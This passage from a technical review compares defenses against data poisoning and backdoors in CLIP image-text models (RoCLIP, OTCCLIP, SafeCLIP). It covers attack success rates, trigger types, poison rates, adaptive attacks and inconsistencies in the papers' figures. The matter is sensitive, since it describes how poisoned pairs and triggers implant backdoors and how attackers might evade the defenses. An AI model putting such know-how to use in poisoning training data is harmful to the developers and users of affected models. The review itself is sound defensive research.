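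RoCLIP nevertheless resisted large attacks in the experiments below. One likely reason is that matching demands less of the model than filtering does. The filter compares a photo with its own false caption, which the model may have memorized. Matching uses a pool of captions from other pairs, so a deer photo falsely captioned as a truck only has to be closer to one caption about deer than to any about trucks. Augmentation may also help by slowing memorization in the ordinary epochs. However, Yang and colleagues show the matching behavior only for the small attack with 15 captions.

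Filtering also did poorly as a defense on its own. Yang and colleagues took the data with 50 false captions per target, removed 75% or 85% of the false pairs, and retrained models on the rest. More than half of the attacks still succeeded, which fits the earlier finding that a handful of false captions can be enough for an attack to work.

### Results against attacks

The main experiment used 1 million random pairs from CC3M and a ResNet-50 image encoder. For the targeted attacks, Yang and colleagues chose 16 images and gave each of them 50 false captions, for a total of 800 poisoned pairs, or 0.08% of the data. Without a defense, the model assigned 15 of the 16 images (93.75%) to the attacker's class. With RoCLIP, it assigned 2 (12.5%). For the backdoor attack, they put a colored patch in the upper left corner of 150 training images (0.015% of the data) and tested the backdoor on 300 other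 images. RoCLIP reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 0%.

The backdoor result says little about the pool, since random crops alone can remove most patches in a corner.

For stronger targeted attacks, Yang and colleagues switched to matching in every second epoch (K = 2). Under these attacks, an undefended model misclassified all targets at every poison rate tested. With RoCLIP, no attacks succeeded at poison rates of 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.5%, and 12.5% of attacks succeeded at 1%.

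These rates appear to count the captions for a single target image, since the paper gives the main experiment's 50 captions as 0.005%. The 1% attack would then use 10,000 captions per image, or 160,000 false pairs for 16 images, far above the 1% limit in the paper's description of the attacker. These runs may have had fewer targets, in which case 12.5% could mean one image out of eight. With so few targets, small differences in success rate mean little. Even if 0 of 16 attacks succeed, the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

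Tests with three other triggers used only 100,000 pairs:

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Poison rate | Success without defense | Success with RoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 90 | 0.09% | 28.0% | 0.33% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 256 | 0.256% | 43.4% | 0.67% |
| Label-consistent | 512 | 0.512% | 97.3% | 0% |

The Blended and warp attacks were weak to begin with. The label-consistent attack was strong, and matching should not have stopped it, for the reason given above. Augmentation more likely stopped it. The weak model may instead have matched many banana photos to captions about other things, breaking the link by accident. A run with the pool but no augmentation could distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report no such run for this attack.

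The best evidence that RoCLIP resists strong attacks comes from *Better Safe than Sorry*, a later paper by the same three researchers. They trained a model with RoCLIP on all of CC3M, using K = 2. They poisoned 0.05% of the pairs (1,500) for targeted poisoning and the patch, and 0.15% (4,500) for the other triggers. Without a defense, the patch and Blended attacks succeeded every time, the warp 96% of the time, targeted poisoning 93.75% and the label-consistent attack 58.3%. With RoCLIP, all five success rates were 0%. These results answer the objection that the original experiments used weak backdoors, at least for stricter matching and up to 3 million pairs.

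RoCLIP did worse on Visual Genome, a dataset of detailed image descriptions. Targeted poisoning still succeeded for 6 of the 16 images, compared with 10 without a defense, and the Blended attack succeeded 9.6% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that Visual Genome's captions describe individual regions of busy scenes. A caption may therefore mention several objects and resemble images of more than one class, which would make the nearest caption a less reliable description of an image.

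An attacker who knows about RoCLIP could choose a wrong class that resembles the right one. A dog photo already lies fairly close to captions about cats, so RoCLIP might match it to one from the caption pool and strengthen the attack. Yang and colleagues tested this with 15 false captions per target and eight pairs of similar categories, such as dog and cat or football and basketball, and report that the defense remained effective. They note that using similar categories also restricts the attacker, who can no longer make the model mistake any image for any class. But eight pairs are a small sample, and 15 captions are far fewer than the 10,000 in their strongest attack. Combining similar categories with that many captions would be a harder test, since many captions would pull the photo over a short distance.

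### What the pool adds to augmentation

RoCLIP combines the pool with augmentation, and each alone stopped most attacks on 100,000 pairs. With only the pool, no targeted attack succeeded, and the backdoor worked on 0.67% of test images. The table also shows three pool sizes with augmentation. The accuracy figures come from linear probes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

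| Pool | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Targeted success | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 captions (2%) | no | 60.1% | 36.5% | 0% | 0.67% |
| 256 captions (0.2%) | yes | 64.5% | 34.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 captions (2%) | yes | 67.1% | 39.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 21,845 captions (20%) | yes | 67.9% | 41.1% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pool made no visible difference to security, but it affected accuracy. With 256 captions, there are fewer captions than ImageNet classes, and many images get a caption about something else. A larger pool makes a good match more likely, but the matched caption is often still less precise than the original. For example, a photo captioned "a golden retriever puppy" might get "a dog on a sofa".

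Augmentation without the pool reached 72.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.1% and 37.4% for ordinary training. Adding RoCLIP's standard pool to augmentation lowered accuracy by 5.8 and 8.8 points, which still left it above ordinary training. The pool also reduced targeted success from 2 images to none, and backdoor success from 1 test image in 300 to none. On this evidence, the added protection does not justify the loss of accuracy. But the attacks were weak, and the pool may help much more against strong ones. Nobody has published a comparison of RoCLIP with augmentation alone on the full-strength attacks in CC3M.

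The pool requires little computing power. Augmentation lengthened the measured training time by about 6%, from 506 to 537 seconds, and the standard pool added less than 2 seconds. Memory use hardly changed. At this scale, the main drawback is lower accuracy.

### The dispute over accuracy

The RoCLIP paper claims that its method has higher linear-probe accuracy than ordinary CLIP, and similar zero-shot accuracy. In its results for 1 million pairs and K = 3, average linear-probe accuracy across ten image datasets rose from 48.8% to 54.7%, with gains on nine. Average zero-shot accuracy fell from 10.4% to 9.3%, with losses on seven.

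Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, almost a third, so "similar" overstates how close the zero-shot results are. The average obscures this drop because accuracy on several of the datasets is only 1% to 4% with either method, which leaves little room to fall. Linear-probe accuracy did improve, but the baseline had no augmentation, and the 100,000-pair experiment suggests that augmentation without the pool would have improved it more.

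The two measures can move in opposite directions because augmentation improves the image vectors, and vague substitute captions do them limited harm. But pairing images with approximate captions in a third of the epochs weakens the alignment between images and texts, which only zero-shot accuracy measures.

*Better Safe than Sorry* reports much worse results for RoCLIP. In the CC3M runs with K = 2, Yang and colleagues found that RoCLIP lost an average of 9.7 points of zero-shot accuracy and 8.3 points in linear probes over the same ten datasets. ImageNet zero-shot accuracy fell from 19.4% to 5.8%. The paper introduces SafeCLIP, a successor that does not apply the contrastive loss to suspect pairs, so the researchers had a reason to emphasize RoCLIP's weaknesses, just as they earlier had a reason to emphasize its strengths.

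Two differences in the set-up explain part of the gap. The rerun used stricter matching, and it trained RoCLIP for 24 epochs while the other models trained for 48. The first difference matters because the original paper had already reported a heavy loss at K = 2. The four collections for which both papers give zero-shot figures at that setting allow a closer comparison:

| Test collection | CLIP, 1 million pairs | RoCLIP, 1 million pairs | CLIP, 3 million pairs | RoCLIP, 3 million pairs |
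|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 21.3% | 48.2% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| Food-101 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 5.5% |
| Caltech-101 | 34.9% | 17.0% | 50.8% | 21.9% |
| Average | 21.1% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

The two papers agree that matching every second epoch (K = 2) substantially hurts model performance. The claim that RoCLIP barely reduces performance applies only to K = 3, where 2 of 16 targeted attacks still succeeded. No published run combines the small performance loss of K = 3 with the stronger protection of K = 2.

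The table also shows that the gap between RoCLIP and ordinary CLIP doubled from 9 points to 18 when the amount of data tripled. RoCLIP's average rose by only 2 points, while ordinary CLIP's rose by almost 12. Part of this difference is due to the ordinary model's longer training on the 3 million pairs, but how much is unknown because the paper gives no result for an ordinary model trained on CC3M for 24 epochs. RoCLIP's shorter schedule is arguably a drawback of the defense anyway, because Yang and colleagues chose it to limit the attacks.

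If matching causes the remaining gap, it would be a serious problem for larger models. More data should help a model learn finer distinctions, which substitute captions blur. A larger pool would counteract this by offering closer matches, but increasing it from 2% to 20% in the small experiment gained only about 1 point.

### OTCCLIP and optimal transport

RoCLIP represents each image and each caption by a single vector, so a caption that fits the background can look similar to the image even if it names the wrong object. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes OTCCLIP, which chooses pool captions by comparing image regions with individual tokens (words or parts of words).

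The comparison uses optimal transport, the problem of moving goods as cheaply as possible from several sources to several destinations. Source u holds an amount $k_u$, destination v needs an amount $q_v$, and moving one unit from u to v costs $C_{uv}$. A transport plan T states how much goes along each route, and the best plan has the lowest total cost:

$$
\min_{T}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{m}T_{uv}\,C_{uv}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{v}T_{uv}=k_u,\quad \sum_{u}T_{uv}=q_v,\quad T_{uv}\ge 0
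$$

The two sums in the conditions require every source to ship its full supply and every destination to receive its full demand. In OTCCLIP, the sources are the image regions and the destinations are the caption's tokens. The cost of a route is 1 minus the similarity between the region's vector and the token's vector, and the matching score of image and caption is 1 minus the total cost.

Take an image with two regions, a deer and snow, and two captions reduced to their main words, "deer, snow" and "truck, snow". Each region ships half of the total and each word receives half. Let the costs be:

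| | "deer" | "snow" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| deer region | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| snow region | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

For the first caption, the best plan sends the deer region to "deer" and the snow region to "snow", for a transport cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. For the second, the best plan costs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, because "truck" must receive its half and nothing in the image resembles it. The scores are 0.75 and 0.40, a difference of 0.35. Averaging the region vectors and the word vectors, then comparing the averages without rescaling them, would give scores of 0.475 and 0.275, a difference of only 0.20. In this example, transport separates the true caption from the false one more clearly.

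Solving the problem exactly takes too long for training. Zhang and colleagues add a term that favors spreading the goods over many routes, which lets the Sinkhorn algorithm approximate the solution quickly. The algorithm starts with a table that gives cheaper routes higher values, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until their sums match the required totals.

After matching, the model trains on the substituted pairs with three losses. The first is the contrastive loss on whole-image and whole-caption vectors, as in RoCLIP. The second is the transport cost between each image's regions and the tokens of its new caption. Reducing this cost draws each token towards the regions it most resembles, and poorly matching parts of a wrong caption receive little weight. The third applies the same calculation within each image and within each caption, and is meant to preserve internal relationships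 that false pairs cannot corrupt.

The third loss is hard to interpret. It measures how far an image's regions must move to match themselves, so its exact minimum is zero for any encoder, because every region can stay where it is. The approximation gives a larger value only because it moves some weight to other regions. The ablation also gives little evidence that this loss helps. Without it, the success rate of targeted attacks stayed at 0%, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than 2 points, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly.

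### OTCCLIP compared with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP

Zhang and colleagues tested the three defenses on 1 million pairs from CC3M and reported these attack success rates:

| Attack | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 93.25% | 11.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 71.0% | 5.31% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.30% | 23.71% | 5.47% | 0.3% |
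| Warp (WaNet) | 97.42% | 26.27% | 3.43% | 0% |

OTCCLIP also did best on two smaller datasets. On MSCOCO, a set of captioned images of everyday scenes, targeted poisoning succeeded for 6.25% of the images with OTCCLIP, compared with 25% with SafeCLIP and 43.75% with RoCLIP. On Visual Genome, the rates were 0%, 6.25% and 37.5%, respectively.

The figures for RoCLIP are difficult to accept at face value. Targeted attacks against it succeed 56.25% of the time on 1 million pairs in the new test, but the rate was 0% in *Better Safe than Sorry* and in the original paper at a poison rate of 0.5%, both with K = 2. The poison rate in the new test is uncertain, because one passage gives 0.05% (500 pairs) for targeted attacks on every dataset and another gives 0.5% (5,000 pairs). Zhang and colleagues also do not state how often their version of RoCLIP matched captions. A higher poison rate alone cannot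 explain the result, since the original RoCLIP withstood 0.5%.

An ablation casts further doubt on better matching as the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced optimal transport with ordinary similarity in their system, the success rate of targeted attacks rose from 0% to 12.5%. They report 56.25% for RoCLIP, which also uses ordinary similarity. Most of the gap between the two systems must therefore come from the added losses, the training settings, or a weak reproduction of RoCLIP.

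Their accuracy comparison brings together results from different experiments:

| Model | Average zero-shot | ImageNet zero-shot | Average linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.4% | 9.6% | 48.8% |
| RoCLIP | 9.3% | 6.6% | 54.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 11.7% | 9.9% | 51.3% |
| OTCCLIP | 13.1% | 10.5% | 56.7% |

The rows for CLIP and RoCLIP are identical to those in the original RoCLIP paper, which used K = 3 and 24 epochs. The SafeCLIP row matches that method's own paper wherever the two overlap. SafeCLIP was trained for 48 epochs and OTCCLIP for 32, so OTCCLIP's lead of 0.9 points over CLIP on ImageNet could come from longer training as much as from better captions. The ablation is more informative because it changes one part at a time. Replacing transport with ordinary similarity lowered zero-shot accuracy from 41.9% to 36.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.5% to 8.6% on ImageNet. Finer matching therefore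 seems to recover some of the accuracy lost by using a caption pool.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OTCCLIP against an attacker who knows the defense and adjusts the trigger until patched images match the false captions well under the transport score. The attack failed every time on MSCOCO and Visual Genome. They do not report how often the same trigger succeeds against an undefended model, so it is unclear whether OTCCLIP stopped the attack or the adjusted trigger would have failed even without the defense.

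OTCCLIP's finer comparison makes training slower. One epoch took 2 hours 7 minutes, against 1 hour 23 minutes with RoCLIP under the same settings. With 1 million images and a pool of 10,000 captions, a full matching epoch involves 10 billion small transport problems. If the pool grows in proportion to the dataset, as under RoCLIP's 2% rule, that number grows with the square of the dataset's size. A fixed pool avoids this, and on 1 million pairs even 1,024 captions kept the success rate of targeted attacks at 0% with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still note that the computation required could be an obstacle for very large datasets.

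## Pretraining that withholds the cross-modal loss from suspect pairs

RoCLIP and OTCCLIP give substitute captions to all images, although nearly all the original captions are harmless. SafeCLIP, the later defense by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, keeps the original captions but applies the contrastive loss between images and captions (the cross-modal loss) only to pairs that already seem to match. It trains on all other images and captions with unimodal losses only. In the developers' own tests, this stopped nearly all attacks and kept average accuracy close to that of ordinary CLIP. But the published percentages leave the size of some attacks unclear, and SafeCLIP's sorting of pairs fails when too many of them are false.

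Bansal's group found that adding unimodal losses to the contrastive loss did little against backdoors. The first version of the SafeCLIP paper, from October 2023, repeats that test on 1 million pairs. Yang and colleagues claim that the added losses can make attacks worse, but they measured only one increase. With 200 poisoned images, backdoor success rose from 54.3% to 66.7%, while with 500 it fell from 100% to 63.3%. Both runs still applied the contrastive loss to the poisoned pairs, which SafeCLIP tries to avoid.

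### The warm-up

SafeCLIP starts with five epochs of purely unimodal training. The loss differs from the one Bansal's group used, because it does not match an image with its own altered copy alone. The program keeps a pool of recent image vectors and looks up the one nearest to the current image, written $\mathrm{NN}(I_j)$. This neighbor then has to pick out the altered copy of the current image from among the altered copies of the whole batch:

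$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NN}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(I_j),\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \mathrm{NN}(I_j),\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}
$$

A second pool does the same for captions. If the nearest neighbor of the deer photo is a photo of another deer, the loss pulls the two photos' vectors together. The false caption "a red truck" likewise moves towards other captions about trucks. As long as triggered images are rare, the nearest neighbor of a dog photo with a trigger patch is usually a dog photo without one, so the patch comes to affect the image's vector less.

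After five epochs, similar images lie close together and so do similar captions, but training has not yet connected the deer photos with the deer captions. The program therefore trains once on all pairs, including the poisoned ones, with the ordinary contrastive loss. It uses a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the usual 0.0005, so each step changes the encoders very little.

The false pair still pulls the deer photo towards trucks during this pass, but thousands of true pairs pull other deer photos towards captions about deer. Since the encoder now gives all these photos similar vectors, a training step that moves one moves the others in much the same direction. The poisoned photo should therefore move with its group, and its false caption with the other truck captions. RoCLIP also depends on true pairs reinforcing one another, but SafeCLIP first groups the images and texts to make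 this more likely.

### Sorting the pairs

The program next computes the cosine similarity between image and caption for every pair. It fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to these similarities, describing them as a blend of two bell curves, one with a lower mean than the other. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating how likely each pair is to belong to each curve and adjusting the curves' means, widths and weights to fit those estimates.

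With $\pi$ for a curve's weight, $\mu$ for its mean and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, the probability that a pair with similarity x belongs to the higher curve is

$$
p(x)=\frac{\pi_H\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)}{\pi_L\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_L,\sigma_L^2)+\pi_H\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)}
$$

Pairs with p above 0.9 form the safe set, and the others form the risky set.

This example assumes that the lower curve has a mean of 0.10 and accounts for 70% of the pairs, while the higher one has a mean of 0.30 and accounts for 30%. Both have a standard deviation of 0.08. The table shows the results for three invented pairs with deer photos. The curve columns give each curve's weighted height at the pair's similarity, without the constant factor that cancels out.

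| Caption | Similarity | Lower curve | Higher curve | p | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a deer in a field" | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.247 | 0.98 | safe |
| "a red truck" (false) | 0.05 | 0.576 | 0.002 | 0.004 | risky |
| "our morning visitor" | 0.25 | 0.121 | 0.247 | 0.67 | risky |

For the first pair, p is 0.247 divided by 0.252. The third caption is true but does not mention a deer, so its similarity is only moderate and the pair ends up in the same set as the false one. With these curves, a pair needs a similarity of about 0.30 for p to reach 0.9, which is the mean of the higher curve, so about half of the well-matched group also stays out.

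At a poison rate of 0.05%, the false pairs are far too few to form their own curve, so the two curves do not represent clean and poisoned data, and almost all the pairs under the lower curve are clean. SafeCLIP tolerates this because wrongly withholding a pair only loses some training signal, whereas a false pair in the safe set could help an attack.

### Training on the two sets

The main phase applies the contrastive loss to altered copies of the safe pairs and the nearest-neighbor loss to the risky images and captions:

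$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeCLIP}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{NN}}(\text{risky set})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{augmented safe set})
$$

The augmentations are the same as in RoCLIP. After each epoch, the method ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the whole dataset. From then on, this schedule determines the size of the safe set instead of the 0.9 threshold. A false pair that has entered the safe set can drop out again if its rank falls.

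On CC3M, the first safe set contained 17.8% of the pairs. It grows by one percentage point per epoch, so after 48 epochs it should contain about 60% to 65%, depending on whether the 48 include the warm-up, leaving more than a third of the pairs in the risky set. Over the whole run, SafeCLIP applies the contrastive loss about as many times as ordinary training does in 17 to 20 epochs.

### Results against the standard attacks

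Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP with the same settings on four datasets: all of CC3M, 1 million pairs from it, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. Each cell shows the attack success rate without a defense, then with SafeCLIP:

| Dataset | Targeted | Patch | Label-consistent | Blended | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 58.3% → 0% | 100% → 0.3% | 96% → 0% |
| 1 million from CC3M | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 71.0% → 0% | 99.3% → 0% | 96.3% → 0% |
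| MSCOCO | 62.5% → 0% | 31.0% → 0% | 71.6% → 0% | 95.3% → 2% | 7.6% → 0% |
| Visual Genome | 62.5% → 0% | 1.3% → 0% | 28.6% → 0% | 90.3% → 5% | 18.6% → 0% |

The poison rate was 0.05% for targeted poisoning and the patch trigger, and 0.15% for the other triggers. The top two rows are the strongest evidence because nearly all the attacks in them worked almost every time without a defense. Several zeros in the lower rows are weak evidence. For example, the patch on Visual Genome failed in 98.7% of cases even without a defense.

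Blended was the only attack that ever succeeded, and cropping cannot remove its pattern. It worked best on the smaller datasets, where the warm-up has fewer true pairs to learn from. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 image encoder with a vision transformer, and both targeted poisoning and the patch attack still failed every time.

### Accuracy

On CC3M, SafeCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was 0.9 points higher than that of ordinary CLIP, and its linear-probe accuracy was 0.5 points higher. The zero-shot average combines gains and losses:

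| Test collection | CLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Caltech-101 | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| Food-101 | 13.0% | 11.1% |

The gains were largest for broad categories such as "dog" or "airplane". Accuracy fell on ImageNet, which has many closely related classes, and on food classification. This would fit a method that favors typical pairs and holds back unusual ones, although accuracy on flower species rose slightly. On pets and car models, both methods scored too close to chance to compare.

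Augmentation complicates the comparison because SafeCLIP trains on altered pairs, and in the earlier RoCLIP experiment augmentation alone raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 11 points. The proper baseline for measuring how much the sorting reduces accuracy would be ordinary CLIP with the same augmentation, which Yang and colleagues do not report. Their results do support the narrower claim that a developer who switches from plain CLIP to SafeCLIP loses little accuracy at this scale.

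Longer training brings more pairs into the contrastive loss. With 1 million pairs, extending training to 64 epochs raised SafeCLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 9.9% to 12.6% on ImageNet and from 39.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-10, and neither targeted poisoning nor the patch attack succeeded. This is encouraging because RoCLIP's developers recommended short training to limit attacks.

The figures for the shorter run already appear in the first version of the SafeCLIP paper, in which Yang and colleagues trained for 32 epochs. Zhang's group used the same figures in its accuracy table for OTCCLIP. Both methods were therefore probably trained for 32 epochs in that comparison, although the main settings in the two papers are 48 epochs for SafeCLIP and 32 for OTCCLIP.

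### Ablations of the warm-up

To see which parts of the warm-up matter, Yang and colleagues varied the number of unimodal epochs and of low-rate passes. The first version counts how many of the poisoned pairs rank among the 30% with the highest similarity. The published version counts how many enter the safe set:

| Unimodal epochs | Low-rate passes | Poisoned pairs in the top 30% (2023) | Poisoned pairs in the safe set (2024) |
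|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 1 | 7.8% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0 | 27.5% | 12.28% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The 12.28% in the published table could be the share of the poisoned pairs that remain, as the accompanying text describes it. The table's column label, which calls it the poison rate in the safe set, must be wrong. Only 0.05% of the data was poisoned, so the rate would be lower than 12.28% even if the safe set contained every poisoned pair.

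Without the low-rate pass, the top 30% of the data contained 27.5% of the poisoned pairs, close to the 30% expected from a random selection. Five epochs of unimodal training therefore do almost nothing by themselves to expose false pairs, because image and text vectors are not yet comparable. Adding the low-rate pass, which connects them, lowers the share to 0.8%. The pass works much better after five unimodal epochs than after one.

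A second pass at the same low learning rate raised the share from 0.8% to 6.8%, which suggests that even very light training on the false pairs soon makes them look like true ones. The size of this effect in the published version is doubtful because 6.8% appears in both columns, which measure different selections. That figure may be left over from the first version.

Another ablation is hard to reconcile with this one. Yang and colleagues raised the learning rate of the single pass tenfold, and targeted poisoning still failed for all 16 images on each of three datasets. One pass at ten times the rate should change the encoders far more than two passes at the original rate. Either the higher rate lets in more poisoned pairs and the later epochs remove them, or the second pass has a smaller effect than it appears to have in the table. Yang and colleagues did not publish the number of poisoned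 pairs left after the pass at the higher rate.

### How many poisoned pairs enter the safe set

The choice of 0.9 as the threshold is a compromise between safety and the amount of usable data. For each threshold, Yang and colleagues give the size of the safe set and its "total poison ratio". They do not say whether this is a share of the safe set or of the whole dataset. The table converts it on the second reading, with 500 poisoned pairs in 1 million and 40 in the 80,000 of MSCOCO:

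| Dataset | Threshold | Data in the safe set | Reported poison ratio | Poisoned pairs | Share of the poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.95 | 5.8% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 million | 0.9 | 11.4% | 0.000375% | 3.75 | 0.75% |
| 1 million | 0.7 | 29.0% | 0.00313% | 31 | 6% |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 45.2% | 0.00625% | 62.5 | 12.5% |
| MSCOCO | 0.95 | 0.7% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| MSCOCO | 0.9 | 10.3% | 0.0025% | 2 | 5% |
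| MSCOCO | 0.7 | 42.3% | 0.0113% | 9 | 23% |
| MSCOCO | 0.5 | 62.7% | 0.0213% | 17 | 43% |

If the ratio referred to the safe set instead, the 114,000 safe pairs among the 1 million would contain 0.43 poisoned pairs at the standard threshold, and the 8,240 safe pairs of MSCOCO would contain 0.2. A single run cannot produce fractional counts. The whole numbers for MSCOCO also support the reading used in the table.

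The figure of 3.75 pairs is an average over 16 target images, so it means 60 pairs in total. The other two figures for the 1 million pairs correspond to totals of 500 and 1,000. In the paper's first version, each target had up to 500 false captions, and the conclusion described this as a poison rate of 0.05%. If the published version counts in the same way, its targeted attacks used 500 captions per image, or 8,000 false pairs in 1 million (0.8%). The 1,500 false pairs mentioned earlier for CC3M would also be per target. SafeCLIP would then have withstood attacks 16 times as large as the stated rate implies. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the paper never gives the total.

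The results reported for the default setting (five unimodal epochs, one low-rate pass and a threshold of 0.9) are also inconsistent. In the warm-up ablation, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs end up in the safe set, but the threshold table implies 0.75% for the 1 million pairs and 5% for MSCOCO. Yang and colleagues do not say which dataset the 0.09% comes from.

On any of these readings, SafeCLIP starts the main phase with a few false pairs in its safe set, and a few can be enough to poison an undefended model. Its 0% attack success rates therefore probably depend on the rest of that phase, when augmentation slows memorization and new rankings can remove false pairs from the safe set.

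The safe set has to grow slowly because the early ranking doesn't fully separate poisoned pairs from clean ones. Directly after the warm-up, the best-matching 45% of the 1 million pairs include an eighth of the poisoned ones. The sorting is weaker on MSCOCO, where the top 63% of the data contains 43% of the poisoned pairs. The safe set eventually grows to these sizes, so the ranking has to improve during training to keep poisoned pairs out.

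The first version tests this with 100,000 pairs, 480 of them poisoned. When Yang and colleagues let the safe set grow by 5% per epoch instead of 1%, the success rate of targeted attacks rose by 37.5 percentage points, equivalent to 6 of the 16 images.

The unimodal loss on the risky set seems to contribute to the better ranking. Without it, targeted poisoning succeeded for 2 of 16 images on each of three datasets, compared with none under the full method. Two successes on one dataset could be chance, but the same result on all three makes a real effect more likely. Replacing nearest neighbors with ordinary copies allowed two to four successes. According to the first version, neighbors made little difference to the sorting under light poisoning, but under heavy poisoning they lowered the share of poisoned pairs in the top 30% by 7.3 points.

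### Training time

Yang and colleagues report that the method adds 29.84% to training time. A unimodal epoch and the low-rate pass each take about as long as an ordinary epoch, fitting the mixture takes 0.35 epochs, and each new ranking takes 0.1. For a 32-epoch run with five unimodal epochs, this adds 5 + 1 + 0.35 + 3.2 = 9.55 epochs, which matches the reported percentage. At the 48 epochs of the main experiments, the same steps add about 23%. Using only one unimodal epoch would reduce the overhead of the 32-epoch run to about 17%, but would weaken the sorting.

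Ranking takes little compute because the program recalculates similarity only for the 30% of pairs that scored highest in the previous epoch. Yang and colleagues report that this leaves about as few poisoned pairs in the safe set as a full recalculation would. But the safe set grows beyond 30%, and the description omits how the program then chooses which pairs to add.

Zhang and colleagues measured a much higher overhead. One SafeCLIP epoch took them 4 hours 11 minutes, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP, whose epochs take only 6% longer than ordinary ones according to SafeCLIP's developers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to SafeCLIP processing both the original and an altered copy of the risky data, which makes up about 75% of the total. That would increase the work by a factor of 1.75, which is not enough to explain a threefold difference. A less efficient implementation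 may account for part of the rest. A developer planning a large run would need to resolve this discrepancy first, since the two estimates differ by far more than the defense's reported overhead.

### Attacks aimed at the method

An attacker who knows about SafeCLIP might target its unimodal training. Yang and colleagues considered an attack that adds a trigger to images of the target class but keeps their true captions. This is meant to make the image encoder associate the trigger with that class even if the pair never reaches the contrastive loss. They tested it on 1 million pairs with up to 1,500 triggered images (0.15%), and no attack succeeded when measured with a linear probe.

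The paper reports that 94.5% of the triggered images were in the risky set after the warm-up. But at the standard threshold, 88.6% of all pairs in this dataset are in the risky set, so the sorting hardly singled these images out. About 80 of the 1,500 triggered images entered the safe set. The zero success rate must come mainly from the nearest neighbors, the augmentation or a weak attack. The paper doesn't give a success rate for an undefended model, which would help distinguish these explanations. CorruptEncoder, which uses random crops to plant a backdoor through the image loss, would be a harder test.

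Another attack comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training data has labels. The attacker adds a series of blended images that lead step by step from an image of the target class to the image the attacker wants misclassified. Yang and colleagues argue that the blends near the first image are harmless, and that those near the second are a weak form of targeted poisoning if they have false captions. They did not test this attack, and their argument treats the blends one at a time, although the attack depends on the whole chain. Nearest-neighbor training might strengthen the chain by pulling successive blends together.

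The multi-trigger attacks used MSCOCO and combined the patch, warp and Blended triggers. In one version, each poisoned image carried several triggers. In another, separate groups of images carried one trigger each, and all groups had captions of the same target class. In a third, each group had its own target class. SafeCLIP reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all three versions.

These attacks were small. The first two versions used 0.05% of the data, or 40 pairs, and in the second version three triggers shared those pairs. Yang and colleagues say elsewhere that they raised the rate for Blended and the warp to 0.15% because lower rates failed to poison CLIP. Even at that rate, the warp succeeded only 7.6% of the time on MSCOCO without a defense. Some of these triggers would probably have failed against ordinary CLIP too, and again there are no undefended rates for comparison.

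### Higher poison rates

SafeCLIP can separate poisoned pairs from clean ones only if the poisoned pairs look like worse matches after the warm-up. Yang and colleagues report that at a poison rate of 0.5%, they could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs. They suggest that a small set of pairs known to be clean would let SafeCLIP handle much higher rates, but they do not test this.

With SafeCLIP, the patch backdoor also had a reported 0% success rate on MSCOCO when 0.5% of the pairs (400) were poisoned. This need not conflict with the earlier finding, which concerns the first sorting rather than the finished model. Random crops remove or cut many patches in the safe set, and later rankings can push out poisoned pairs. The patch was also a weak attack on MSCOCO, with a 31% success rate at 0.05% poisoning and no defense. On the 1 million pairs, where the patch was strong, no result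 is reported for 0.5%. The MSCOCO result is therefore poor evidence that SafeCLIP withstands heavy poisoning in general.

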